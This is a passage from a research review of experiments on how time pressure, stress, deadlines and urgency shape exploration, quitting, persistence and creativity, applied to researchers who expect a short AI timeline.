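
The experiment found that time pressure increased repetition rather than switching. If this result applies to research, hurried researchers would probably stay too long with weak directions rather than change direction too often.

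The two analyses disagree about whether people under the time limit still slightly preferred uncertain options or avoided them. The 2019 analysis found avoidance, but its model had no term for repeating the last choice. People know a lot about an option they keep repeating, so without that term, inertia can look like a dislike of the unknown. The later model accounts for inertia, which makes the slight preference it found more believable, although the researchers changed other settings too. The difference could matter in practice, because a reminder to consider alternatives might be enough to overcome inertia but might do little for someone who dislikes the unknown.

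### Whether exploring less saves effort

Wu and colleagues interpret the change as "resource-rational", meaning that people made good use of the limited thinking they could do. The reaction times support this. People were slower to choose options they were uncertain about, which suggests that taking uncertainty into account requires time. When there isn't enough time, it can make sense to use a quicker rule, as when someone late for a train buys the same sandwich as last time. People in the experiment also had another reason to avoid slow choices, because they earned nothing if they missed the time limit.

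However, the researchers did not work out the best strategy for the 400-millisecond limit, so they could not check whether people reduced their exploration by the right amount. People with a larger uncertainty bonus under the limit tended to earn more, so some people may have reduced their exploration too much.

*Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints* (Brown, Hallquist and colleagues, 2022) compared people with simulated players. It made the task harder by adding options and memory demands, and did not limit time. In the experiment, 95 students chose slices of a pie on a screen, and each slice paid a nickel with a fixed probability between 35% and 65%. The pie had four or eight slices, and students either saw past results on the screen or had to remember them. The researchers dictated the first few choices, which in some blocks left at least one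 slice untried, and then gave the students 30 free choices.

In the easiest version, with four slices and past results on display, the students' uncertainty bonus was 2.48 (on a different scale from the one in the table). It fell by 3.92 with eight slices and by 2.80 when they had to remember the results, so either change was enough to eliminate their preference for uncertain slices. The memory result fell slightly short of the researchers' own threshold for a clear effect, but a simple count of choices supports it, because students who had to remember the results picked untried slices less often. The count showed no clear drop with eight slices, so the evidence for that effect comes mainly from the model.

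The simulated players earned most when they hardly explored, whether the pie had four slices or eight. Even in the easiest version, the students had been exploring too much, so cutting back moved them closer to the best strategy. The payoffs probably help explain this, since the slices did not differ enormously and players who settled for a middling one lost little. In simulations with only two slices, some exploration did help, provided players otherwise chose fairly consistently.

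Neither extra slices nor extra memory demands clearly made the students more likely to repeat their last choice. Perhaps hurry in particular, rather than mental strain in general, leads people to repeat choices, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

People sometimes avoid the option they know less about, even when nobody is hurrying them. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people drew cards from pairs of decks on four tables to learn which deck in each pair had more cards of a given colour. They earned nothing while learning, and the learning stage could end without warning at any point after the first ten draws. On each draw they chose between two of the tables. They usually chose the one they knew less about. On about a fifth of draws they knew very little about either table, and then they chose the one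 they knew better. This made their decisions faster and did not impair their learning. Similarly, a newcomer to a research field might do well to understand one topic before sampling several others.

### Stress and anxiety

People who feel short of time may also be stressed or anxious, and those feelings can last far longer than a 400-millisecond limit. *Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making* (Lenow, Constantino and colleagues, 2017) studied stress with a foraging task, in which people choose between a known option and unknown ones elsewhere, as berry pickers do when deciding whether to leave a bush. Acute stress and recent chronic stress, the latter measured by questionnaire, were both associated with staying longer than was optimal. Lenow and colleagues suggest that stress affects how good people think their surroundings are. If it makes the alternatives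 look worse, a stressed researcher might keep a weak project because the other options seem even weaker.

More recent evidence on acute stress is less supportive. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, trained 129 people in habits that won money or avoided losing it. They put some participants through a standard stress procedure and found no evidence that it made people rely more on habit. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that people under threat fall back on familiar responses, but a brief laboratory stressor may not be the kind of threat the theory describes.

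*Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* (2026) notes that many studies have found no significant effect of acute stress on economic choices. But in laboratory research, longer-lasting stress made people more risk-averse and more inclined to discount later rewards. Any stress from a short AI timeline would probably last months or years, so the findings on longer-lasting stress are more relevant.

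Research on anxiety and exploration has produced mixed results. *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety* (2024) found six studies, three of which linked anxiety to more exploration and three to less. Anxious people explored more in standard bandit tasks but less in foraging tasks, the horizon task and bandit tasks with volatile payoffs. According to the review, Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023) found that anxious people did less directed exploration and also underestimated how uncertain the options were, which would give them less reason to explore.

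*Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* (2022) also found less directed exploration in people with more severe anxiety and depression. The study scored directed exploration as the increase, from short games to long ones, in how often people picked the less-seen machine. Much of the difference in scores came from the short games, which had a single free choice. In those games, people with more severe symptoms picked the less-seen machine more often, even though they could not use what they learned, and this higher starting point lowered their scores. They had trouble adjusting to the horizon, which is different from exploring too little.

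Anxious people may also differ from others in many ways besides anxiety. Li, Lavalley and colleagues (2024), in *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders*, avoided this problem by making people anxious during the horizon task. Participants played once normally and once while breathing through a mask that resisted each breath. The resistance made no difference to directed exploration in the 58 healthy people. In the 61 people with depression or an anxiety disorder, it reduced directed exploration from 5.69 to 4.89, closer to the healthy group's level. It had no clear effect on random exploration in either group. The evidence that the two groups responded differently was weak (p = .048), and the experiment gives little reason to think that brief anxiety makes healthy people explore less.

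*The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* (2025) found that more anxious people sought more information in a task where the information had no practical use. One possible explanation it offers is that anxious people both want information and dislike variable payoffs. An unfamiliar option in a bandit task provides information but risks a bad payoff, so anxiety could make people more or less likely to try it. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) found no link between people's exploration in bandit tasks and their scores on personality and psychiatric assessments. How anxious researchers seem is therefore probably a poor guide to how widely they will search.

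### Experiments in which pressure increased exploration

Some earlier experiments appear to contradict the finding that time pressure reduces exploration. Wu and colleagues cite work by Olschewski and colleagues in which people whose mental capacity was strained chose less consistently and picked the best option less often. They also cite an experiment by Madan, Spetch and Ludvig (2015), in which time pressure made people keener on risky options, and a similar result in monkeys. But in other work they cite, people under time pressure repeated previous actions even when this led to serious errors.

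Part of the disagreement may come from studies that count mistakes or a taste for gambles as exploration. Krueger and colleagues found a taste for gambles in their players, who picked the less-seen machine more often when they were losing points than when they were winning them. This difference was about the same whether players had one choice left or six, so it did not reflect a wish to learn.

The difference between gains and losses may also explain part of the conflict more directly. In a 1985 experiment by Busemeyer, time pressure pushed people towards a known payoff when they stood to gain and towards an uncertain one when they stood to lose. Every payoff in the 400-millisecond experiment was positive, so its results may not hold for losses. Research could be closer to either case, because a scientist can see a failed project as lost time or as a gain that did not happen.

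People can also cope with pressure either by deciding faster on less evidence, which makes their choices more erratic, or by repeating what they did before, which saves them a decision. Wu and colleagues found signs of both in the same people. The balance between the two may depend on the task, so one experiment could find more varied choices and another less varied ones. The results for mental load are inconsistent too. Brown and colleagues report that one experiment found less exploration when people did a separate memory task at the same time, while another found no effect.

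### How far these games resemble research

The most plausible reason for the fall in directed exploration is that people can't weigh up uncertainty in 400 milliseconds, which is only long enough to look at the screen and press a key. This reason may not apply to researchers who feel rushed, because they may still have a week to choose a project, which is enough time to think about what they don't know. The horizon task avoids this problem by varying the horizon instead of the time for each choice, though its players know their exact horizon. Neither experiment varied both, so we can't tell whether the two effects add up.

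The stakes were small, and players saw the result of each choice at once. Feedback is slower in research, which could make repetition more harmful, because people would see fewer bad results that might prompt them to change course. Slower feedback could also make people choose more carefully than they would for a few dollars.

The experimenters also supplied all the options. Scientists have to think of most of their options themselves, and pressure might affect how many they come up with more than how they choose among them. Players could also switch keys without penalty, while a researcher who changes direction may need to learn new methods and leave months of work unfinished. Researchers could therefore have good reasons to stay with a direction that players in a bandit task don't have.

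## Experiments on which tasks people pick and when they give up

On an ordinary day, a researcher chooses among tasks that differ in value and due date, and may also have to decide whether to continue a half-finished one. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run experiments on both decisions. These experiments give more reason to expect people to quit good work too early than to stick with bad work too long, although few test how time pressure affects quitting.

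### Urgent tasks over better-paid ones

People sometimes choose a task because it has to be done soon, even if another task pays more. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) tested this in five experiments in *The Mere Urgency Effect*. In one, which the Portland Press Herald describes, 124 people chose between two tasks writing product reviews. One paid three chocolates and the other five, and 13% of people chose the three. In another group, people were told that the three-chocolate task had to be finished within 10 minutes and the five-chocolate task within 24 hours, and 31% chose the three.

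The short deadline did not really constrain people. Government Executive (2018) reports that they knew the task would take three minutes and had 10 minutes to do it. When the reward was a gift card, some people still chose an urgent task that paid $20 over a less urgent one that paid $25.

Outside the laboratory, it often makes sense to do the urgent task first. Someone with time for both of those tasks can earn $45, but only by starting with the one that expires. *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that the participants weren't planning to do the better-paid task afterwards and didn't think the urgent one was easier. They seem to have paid attention to the time windows instead of the payoffs. Reminding people of the payoffs at the moment of choice weakened the effect. It was stronger in people who considered themselves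 generally busy.

*Sooner Rather Than Later* connects the effect to "precrastination", a tendency to get things done as soon as possible even when that takes extra effort. On this view, people may do the urgent task so they don't have to remember it. A reminder of the payoffs doesn't reduce what people have to remember, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the reminder could still make the larger reward seem worth the trouble.

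A short AI timeline on its own gives every research direction the same end date, so it shouldn't produce a mere urgency effect. The effect is more likely when some projects have much nearer deadlines than others. A researcher might put off a two-year project to test a model that came out last week, because the test will attract attention only this month. If such tests keep coming up, the researcher could abandon the longer project without deciding to. The experiments suggest an easy precaution, which is to write down what each project would be worth if it succeeded and look at the list before choosing.

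Newly arrived work may also disrupt the order in which people do things. In an experiment reported in *What's in a Queue?* (2026), people worked through a queue of short jobs. They took jobs out of order about 28% of the time in the 30 seconds after a new job arrived, and 11% of the time once more than a minute had passed. They also worked faster just after an arrival, with no detectable change in quality. They may have taken more jobs out of order then simply because they had more to choose from, and doing jobs out of order isn't always a mistake.

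### Expecting too little from more work

People also have to judge what they would gain by continuing. Lucas and Nordgren (2015), in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, asked people to work on a task for a few minutes, predict how much more they would produce in a second period of the same length, and then carry on. In the first study, 24 students thought of original things to eat or drink at Thanksgiving. On average, they came up with 22 ideas in the first ten minutes, expected 10 more in the next ten, and produced 15.

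So the students were right that ideas would come more slowly, but they expected too steep a fall. Outside judges rated the later ideas as slightly more original than the early ones, at 1.88 instead of 1.76 on a three-point scale. The size of the error depended on the task:

| Task | People | Average prediction | Average result | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving food and drink | 24 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 0.75 |
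| Creative uses of peanut butter in food | 99 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 0.72 |
| Common uses of peanut butter in food | 100 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Word puzzles that call for insight | 75 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 0.52 |
| Endings for comedy sketches, by performers | 45 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 0.32 |
| Arithmetic story problems | 74 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.13, not significant |

In the word puzzles, people looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "table" for manners, round and tennis. Making a prediction might have given people a target to beat, so Lucas and Nordgren ran another study in which half the participants made no prediction. The two groups produced almost exactly the same number of ideas.

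The comedy performers came from a large American sketch festival and averaged about seven years of experience. They made a smaller error than the students. But performers with more experience were no more accurate than those with less, so expertise may help less than we hope.

Lucas and Nordgren think people underestimate the value of persistence because creative work feels difficult, and they take the difficulty as a sign that they are running out of ideas. People who found the first period of the word puzzles harder underestimated themselves more. This link was close to zero for arithmetic, but the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant, so the explanation has only modest support.

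The last study most closely resembles a decision to drop a project. Participants spent four minutes thinking of ways for a cancer charity to raise money, earning two cents per idea. They could then pay to continue for another four minutes or switch to an unrelated task that paid nothing. The researchers told them that earlier participants had averaged five more ideas, worth ten cents. When continuing cost one cent, 32 of 46 people paid, compared with 17 of 45 when it cost six cents.

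When continuing cost one cent, 14 people still switched, even though one more idea would have made a profit and switching saved no time. People who switched earned 17 cents in total, while those who paid to continue earned 37. A group with no option to switch earned 30. Comparing the switchers with this group probably exaggerates what they lost, because it included people who would have wanted to continue and may have been better at the task. The amounts were also tiny, and some people may have gladly given up a few cents for a change of activity. Still, people who had found the first period difficult were more likely to switch, even after the researchers controlled for how many ideas they had produced.

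If the same thing happens in research, people will drop directions when the work starts to feel hard, perhaps well before they know whether the direction is any good. However, none of these tasks had a dead end. There was always another use for peanut butter to find, whereas a research direction may be hard because its central idea is wrong. A week without new ideas is much weaker evidence against a direction than a failed prediction, which a scientist should take seriously.

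The work periods were also very short. Kellogg Insight (2016) cautioned that it was unclear whether the results would hold over hours, days or weeks. Lucas and Nordgren (2020), in *The creative cliff illusion*, partly addressed this with eight further studies, one of which ran over several days. They asked about the quality of ideas instead of the number. People expected their creativity to fall as they went on, but on average it stayed level or rose. *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* suggests that people may notice ideas coming more slowly and conclude that the ideas are getting worse.

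In a caption-writing contest, people who thought their best ideas would come early submitted fewer captions, and poorer ones. The illusion was weaker in people who often did creative things in everyday life. That may partly protect scientists, though several days is short compared with most research projects.

Everyone in a given study had the same amount of time, so we don't know whether pressure makes these errors worse. It might, if being rushed makes creative work feel harder. But pressure can also make people try harder. In the three studies in *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, people had to reach goals within a limited number of trials. The researchers defined deadline pressure as the work left divided by the trials left, so someone with ten units of work and 20 trials left faces a pressure of 0.5. As predicted, people chose more effort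 as this ratio rose. On average, they reached between 62% and 70% of their goals. A researcher who is behind on a paper may therefore work harder on it instead of giving up, at least while the goal still looks reachable.

### Continuing because of what is already spent

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of the time, money or effort already spent on it. Suppose a scientist has spent ten months building a dataset and needs two more to get a modest result from it, but another project would give a better result in the same two months. The scientist should switch, because the ten months can't be recovered either way.

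Past work can be a good reason to continue if it has reduced the work that remains. If the scientist would need eight months for the other project, finishing the dataset first could be sensible. Outside observers have difficulty telling this reasoning from a sunk-cost error, especially when time is short, because people then have good reason to prefer projects that are nearly done.

Time pressure could plausibly strengthen the sunk-cost effect. People with 400 milliseconds to choose tended to repeat their last choice, and people who have "frozen" on an answer stop considering alternatives. *Workplace precrastination* suggests that employees who rush to finish tasks may feel compelled to continue because of the effort they have already put in. The paper proposes this while developing a questionnaire and does not test it in an experiment on sunk costs.

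Pressure could also weaken the sunk-cost effect, since someone concentrating on the next two months may think less about the past ten. To test this, experimenters would need to vary how much people had already spent separately from how much work remained, and give some of them less time to decide. Until there is good evidence of that kind, we should not assume that hurried researchers are either more or less prone to sunk-cost errors than others.

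### Long deadlines can lead to quitting too

More time does not always help people finish a task. Zhu and two colleagues described a "mere deadline effect", in which people take a distant deadline as a sign that a task is difficult. According to Ercolano, this happened in three experiments even though the deadline's length was unrelated to the task. People with longer deadlines planned to spend more time and money, and the researchers argue that these higher estimates can lead people to delay or quit.

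The blog Great Stuff From Your Printer (2019) describes one of the experiments, in which volunteers at a community centre had either seven or 14 days to answer a short online survey about retirement planning. Those with 14 days gave more thoughtful answers but were more likely to put the survey off or skip it. A manager who cared mostly about the quality of the answers might therefore have preferred the longer deadline.

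The effect was weaker when a task had a clear procedure or when people had done similar work before. Research directions rarely have a clear procedure, so a vague five-year programme could seem more daunting than the same work divided into three-month questions. Experienced researchers should be less susceptible than students. A short first deadline might help someone start on an unfamiliar direction they keep putting off.

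### Deadlines along the way

If distant deadlines cause delay, an obvious remedy is to add earlier ones. The best-known evidence comes from Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), who paid people to find errors in three long texts within three weeks. Some had evenly spaced deadlines for the three texts, some could set their own, and some had only the final deadline. Many people chose to set themselves deadlines, which helped somewhat, but those with evenly spaced deadlines did best.

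This result has not replicated. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the experiment with 124 people and preregistered their methods. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves earlier deadlines did so, as in the original. But the three groups did not differ detectably in errors found, days late or money earned. The F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, was below 0.4 for each measure, and the threshold for significance was 3.07. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier gave the same result.

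Hyndman and Bisin could not get the original instructions, and they moved the task from paper to a computer. Many of their participants also failed to submit some or all of the texts, whereas everyone in the original study seems to have finished. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the most, 52% of texts, but chance could easily explain the difference. The replication can't rule out a small benefit, but it doesn't support the large one found in the original study.

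In other experiments, early deadlines did harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study by Burger, Charness and Lynham, in which people earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of studying over five weeks. More than 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log around 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In earlier work, Hyndman and Bisin found that people left tasks until close to each deadline and then ran out of time because they had misjudged the difficulty.

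Binding deadlines remove the chance to catch up after a bad week. A research team could lose good projects in the same way if it drops every project that fails a check after two weeks. A check that only prompts the team to reconsider the project carries less of that risk, but none of these experiments tested such a check.

### Pressure and quitting in the same experiment

The studies of long and early deadlines varied the time people had, and some recorded whether people finished. But failing to finish a survey or a proofreading job is different from leaving one line of work for another that looks better. The charity study offered that choice, and the mere urgency experiments varied the deadline, but neither did both.

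An experiment closer to research could combine them. People would work on a hard creative problem for an hour or more, some with plenty of time and some with little, and could switch to a different problem at any point. The experimenters would need to know roughly what each problem was worth at each stage to see whether pressure made people leave promising problems sooner, stay with poor ones longer, or both.

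## Timed tests of creativity and insight

People usually score higher on creativity tests when they have longer to work on them. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over how to run the tests, described in *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019). In 1965 the psychologists Wallach and Kogan recommended letting people take as long as they wanted. In 1971 another psychologist, Guilford, objected that people with plenty of time might invent strategies that change what the tests measure.

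To settle that dispute, researchers only needed to know whether time limits change scores, not whether a short limit lowers them by making people feel pressed or just by stopping them sooner. The difference matters when applying the results to research, because a scientist who feels rushed all year still has the whole year to work in.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. Said-Metwaly and colleagues pooled studies in which some people had a short time limit and others had a longer one or none, as did *Is more time better for divergent thinking?* (Paek, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, 2021). *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025) are meta-analyses of experiments that put people under stress. Huang and Yu counted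 time pressure as one kind of stress.

| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Said-Metwaly and colleagues | 12 studies of time limits (57 effects) | 0.81 standard deviations higher with more time |
| Paek and colleagues | 22 studies of time on divergent thinking tests (237 effects) | g = 0.67 in favour of more time |
| Byron and colleagues | 76 experiments on stress | Depends on the kind and strength of stress |
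| Huang and Yu | Experiments on stress | d = −0.20 overall; d = −0.45 for non-social stressors, including time pressure |

The signs differ because the first two meta-analyses measure the benefit of more time and the last measures the harm from stress. An effect of 0.81 means that a random person given more time has about a 72% chance of outscoring a random person given less, and an effect of 0.67 means about a 68% chance. The first two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

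Huang and Yu's estimate of −0.45 covers physical stress as well as time pressure, but they found that time pressure reduced adults' creativity more than any other kind of stress.

*(Re)thinking outside the box* (Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues, 2022) pooled research on constraints and creative performance. Zhang and colleagues list it among the studies that link time pressure to less creativity.

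### How large the benefit of time really is

Of the 57 effects that Said-Metwaly and colleagues collected, 47 favoured the longer limit, seven favoured the shorter one and three were zero. The direction is therefore fairly consistent. The size is much less certain, and there are several reasons to think 0.81 is too high:

- When a study tried several time limits, the researchers compared only the shortest with the longest.
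- They had to leave out six studies that reported too few numbers. Two of these were among the studies they had cited as contradicting a benefit from more time.
- A statistical test for publication bias (the tendency for journals to print positive results) gave a warning for the overall average, though not for originality.
- They rated none of the 12 studies as high in quality. Five were moderate and seven were weak.

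Three unusually large effects came from a single study by Preckel and colleagues. Said-Metwaly and colleagues removed these effects one at a time, and the average stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. Each check left the other two in, so it doesn't show how much the three together affect the average. The ten American studies averaged 0.55, while the two studies from Canada and Germany averaged 2.40. The American figure is probably the better guide, and it would mean that a person given more time outscores a person given less about 65% of the time.

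Said-Metwaly and colleagues concluded that longer limits raise originality, but found no convincing evidence that they affect the number or variety of ideas. Even so, the average effects were similar for originality (0.89), number (1.02) and variety (0.74). The last two were not statistically significant because they rested on fewer and more scattered results. An effect on number is also what we should expect, since people given ten minutes to list uses for a brick would almost certainly list more than people given two.

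Paek and colleagues also found that each extra minute helps less than the one before. Cutting a test from four minutes to two should therefore hurt performance more than cutting it from 20 to 18. So studies that use very tight limits will tend to find large effects, which may be a poor guide to what happens when people lose a small part of a generous allowance.

### Less time or more pressure

A short time limit may make people feel pressured, and it also gives them less time to produce ideas. Having less time would lower scores even if nobody felt pressured.

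A person who never notices the time might list eight uses for a brick in the first two minutes, one of them unusual, and four more in the next two minutes, two of them unusual. A two-minute test would record one unusual idea out of eight, and a four-minute test would record three out of 12. The person would look more original on the longer test, even though time pressure didn't affect them.

Real people follow roughly this pattern, which psychologists call the serial order effect. They think of common ideas first and rarer ones after using those up. Said-Metwaly and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Beaty and Silvia in which people produced ideas fastest in the first few minutes and then slowed sharply, while their ideas kept getting more original. Originality also rose slightly over time in Lucas and Nordgren's Thanksgiving task.

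The way researchers score originality adds to the problem. Of the divergent thinking studies that tested time limits and reported originality, five scored how rare the ideas were and one rated only each person's best ideas. Rarity scores are often counts of uncommon ideas, so a longer list gets a higher score even if its ideas are no better on average. A longer list also gives people more to pick from when only the best ideas count. None of these studies corrected for length by dividing originality by the number of ideas. Even that would not remove the serial order effect, since the share of unusual ideas in the brick example doubles from one in eight to one in four.

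One comparison suggests that having less time explains much of the difference. In Paek and colleagues' data, the benefit was 0.49 in studies that compared a timed test with an untimed one, and 0.90 in studies that compared different amounts of time. If being timed caused most of the harm, removing the limit should help at least as much as extending it. Said-Metwaly and colleagues found a similar gap in the number of ideas. The benefit was 2.25 when the longer condition had its own time limit and 0.10 when it had none.

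This makes sense if people with no limit stop early. Lucas and Nordgren found that people underestimate what they would gain by continuing, so someone who is free to leave might stop after five minutes, while someone with a fixed 15 minutes has to keep trying. Said-Metwaly and colleagues suggest instead that people need some time pressure to stay focused. Either explanation could be true. Only three of their 12 studies gave the longer condition a time limit, so the gap may also come from other differences between the studies.

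### Designs that separate the two

The most direct way to separate the effect of expecting a short deadline from the effect of having less time is to tell one group it has two minutes and another that it has ten, then score only the first two minutes of each. Both groups would have worked for the same time, so any difference would come from how long they expected to have. People who expect ten minutes might start slowly on purpose, though, so the experimenter would need to look at the quality of the early ideas as well as their number.

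Experimenters can also keep the time equal and change the amount of work, as Baumann did with anagrams, or raise stress by means other than time pressure. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) took the second approach in *Acute Stress Shapes Creative Cognition in Trait Anxiety*, with 52 young people, half of them prone to anxiety. Everyone took two creativity tests before and after the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people typically give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of judges. Experimenters can use this method without changing the length of the creativity tests, but being judged may feel quite different from being rushed.

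Another approach is to restore some of what people lose when time is short. *'Alexa, Do You Know Anything?'* (2019) examines whether an AI assistant that searches for new information could make teams more creative when they have little time. If it did, that would suggest rushed teams are less creative mainly because they can't search enough. But the assistant might also help by making people feel calmer, so the experimenter would have to measure felt pressure too.

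Finally, researchers can look at what people do after the time limit is removed. If a change persists once everyone has enough time, having had less time to work can't directly explain it. Two older experiments used this approach.

### Effects that outlast the deadline

Kelly and McGrath (1985) had four-person groups work on two tasks in a row with different time limits. Groups that began with a short limit worked faster and did poorer work, and they carried that pace into the second task even though they had more time for it. The groups seem to have formed a habit. If research teams do the same, a team that spends its first months rushing towards a conference may keep producing quick, conventional work afterwards. A team that notices this could set aside a slower period to reconsider how it works.

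Another possible reason for the carry-over is that a group learns from its first answer what counts as good enough, and so learns a low standard as well as a fast pace. It isn't clear how long such habits last outside a single laboratory session.

Later work supports part of the finding. *'Alexa, Do You Know Anything?'* cites several studies, including a 1991 paper by Kelly and Karau, in which teams with less time produced less creative solutions. Having fewer minutes to work could explain this immediate effect, and the results don't show whether it carries over to later tasks.

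Amabile, DeJong and Lepper (1976) studied how deadlines affect people's interest in a task rather than their pace. They had students play a word game that most people enjoy, some with a deadline and some without. Those given a deadline showed less interest in the game afterwards, when they were free to do as they liked.

This result helped support a theory Amabile developed in the following years. As Said-Metwaly and colleagues summarise it, people who feel constrained from outside become less interested in a task for its own sake, and so are less likely to think creatively about it. The 1976 experiment tested whether a deadline reduces interest, but did not show that the students became less creative.

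It also matters that the experimenter imposed the deadline on these students, whereas a scientist who believes little time is left has reached that view through their own reasoning. That belief could even make the work more absorbing, if it makes the work seem more important. Deadlines set by a funder or a manager are more like the one in the experiment.

### Insight under a time limit

In most of the studies in the meta-analyses, people had to come up with many ideas. Time limits seem to affect performance differently on insight problems, which require a single answer.

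Salvi and colleagues (2016) gave people timed puzzles, including word problems and visual ones, and asked after each answer whether it had come in a flash of insight or through step-by-step analysis. In all four experiments, insight answers were correct more often than analytic ones. Analytic answers given in the last seconds before the limit were especially likely to be wrong, but insight answers did not show this pattern.

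Salvi and colleagues' explanation is that someone working step by step always has a partial answer, which they can turn into a guess when time runs out. An insight arrives all at once, so a person still waiting for one has nothing to base a guess on and leaves the problem blank.

In research, hurried analysis would produce mistakes that others can find and correct. But if a problem needs a new way of seeing it, researchers in a hurry would produce nothing, and nobody would notice the missing idea. A lab that judges the harm done by hurry by counting errors in its papers would overlook these missing ideas.

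This finding calls for caution because people labelled their own answers. Someone who feels sure of an answer may be more inclined to call it an insight, which would make insights look more accurate than they are. The finding also concerns the timing of answers under a single time limit, so it doesn't show whether a tighter limit prevents insights. To test that, an experimenter would have to vary the limit and then give everyone extra time to see how many of the missing solutions eventually come.

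### Aiming to succeed or to avoid failure

In four experiments, Roskes and colleagues (2013) found that time pressure harmed performance more in people trying to avoid failure than in people trying to succeed. The pattern appeared across three types of task, and the researchers found no evidence that stress-related emotions caused it.

The comparison partly avoids the confound because both groups lost the same number of minutes, but they may not have needed the same amount of time. Roskes argues in a later theoretical paper, *Constraints that Help or Hinder Creative Performance*, that trying to avoid a bad outcome makes people think in a focused, systematic and effortful way, which researchers have often linked to lower creativity. People who work this way probably need more time, so a short limit may cut off more of their work.

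Said-Metwaly and colleagues draw on the 2013 experiments for a different explanation, that people under time pressure shift some of their attention from the task to the clock. If so, it might help to hide the clock or let someone else keep track of the schedule, though hiding the clock will do little if careful thinkers simply need longer.

Said-Metwaly and colleagues excluded these experiments from the 0.81 average because they tested convergent thinking, in which people look for a single correct answer. Their results may apply more to solving a well-defined technical problem than to coming up with a new line of research.

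These experiments do bear on how people in a threatened field might react to a shortage of time. A researcher who thinks "we have five years to make this work" and one who thinks "we have five years before disaster" have the same forecast, but the second may suffer more from the pressure. The experiments did not test that comparison, and the goals they used were far milder than a fear of disaster.

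Roskes and colleagues repeated their main result within one paper, as did Salvi and colleagues. Independent replications would be more convincing for all four findings, since an independent attempt to replicate Ariely and Wertenbroch's result on deadlines failed.

### Competition, evaluation and control

Some kinds of pressure seem to do little harm, and a few may help. Byron and colleagues found that mild judgement increased creativity compared with no judgement, while heavy judgement reduced it. Huang and Yu, drawing on 15 more years of research, found the same pattern, but the benefit of mild judgement was small and only the harm from heavy judgement was statistically significant. It seems safer to conclude that mild judgement is harmless than that it makes people more creative.

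Competition had a slightly positive effect in Huang and Yu's data, but again it was not significant overall. Children became less creative when they competed, while adolescents and adults appeared to benefit. People who saw the task as a test became less creative.

Byron and colleagues also found that the less control people had, the less creative they were, with no sign of a helpful middle level. *The Creative Brain Under Stress* explains control here as the extent to which people believe their actions can affect the outcome. A tight deadline leaves some people in control, because they can still meet it by working harder or doing less, while others can do nothing to meet it. Studies that vary only the length of a deadline miss this difference.

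Whether people feel they can control a threat could matter a great deal for long-range worries. Two scientists may both think that a danger is a few years away, but one believes that good work could prevent it and the other believes that nothing will. Byron and colleagues' results suggest that the second would lose more creativity. However, the experiments they pooled used laboratory stressors, and general pessimism about the future may affect creativity differently from a puzzle that people can't control.

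### Limits on materials and requests for originality

Shaw (2024), in *Constraints and Creativity*, compared limits on time with limits on materials in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Time limits did not affect creativity, while limits on materials increased it. The effect of limiting materials depended on whether there was also a time limit. Similarly, in some experiments on scarcity, people who thought about having few resources came up with more inventive uses for products.

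Shaw's result fits Tromp's distinction between the two kinds of limit. With fewer kinds of block, a player can't build the obvious house and has to think of something else, whereas a shorter session doesn't force that. But this is a single study presented as a conference poster, and the lack of an effect from time limits may only mean that the limits were loose. Acar and van Knippenberg, in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, describe the wider research on constraints as fragmented and conflicting, so it is a poor basis for a general rule.

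Asking for original ideas is another way to guide people's search. Said-Metwaly and colleagues pooled 38 studies that compared ordinary instructions with an explicit request to be creative. The request raised originality by 0.83 standard deviations, about as much as extra time did. People asked to be creative are less likely to settle for the first adequate idea.

The request raised originality by 1.84 in untimed tests but by only 0.49 in timed ones, and the timed gain could be due to chance. People may need time to get past common ideas, even when they know they should. Telling a rushed team to think boldly will therefore probably help originality less than the overall average suggests. The exact sizes are unreliable because the timed and untimed results come from different studies and the originality scores showed signs of publication bias.

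### From minutes to months

Nearly all of these studies measure what people can do in a single sitting, whereas researchers can leave a problem, read something unrelated and come back to it a week later. A study by Torrance compared a timed test with a take-home version, which is closer to how scientists work, but Said-Metwaly and colleagues excluded it because its conditions differed too much from those of the other studies.

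The levelling-off that Paek and colleagues found may also not apply to longer projects. People run short of uses for a brick because the brick never changes, but a scientist who spends another six months on a question can run an experiment, and its result may suggest ideas nobody could have had at the start. The value of extra time could then rise again after staying flat for a long time.

Jobs also differ from tests because people can respond to pressure by working longer hours or dropping other tasks. This may partly explain why Yuan, Wu and Xie (2024), in *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes*, found an average correlation of only .03 between time pressure and innovative performance at work.

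## Experiments on the scarcity mindset and their replications

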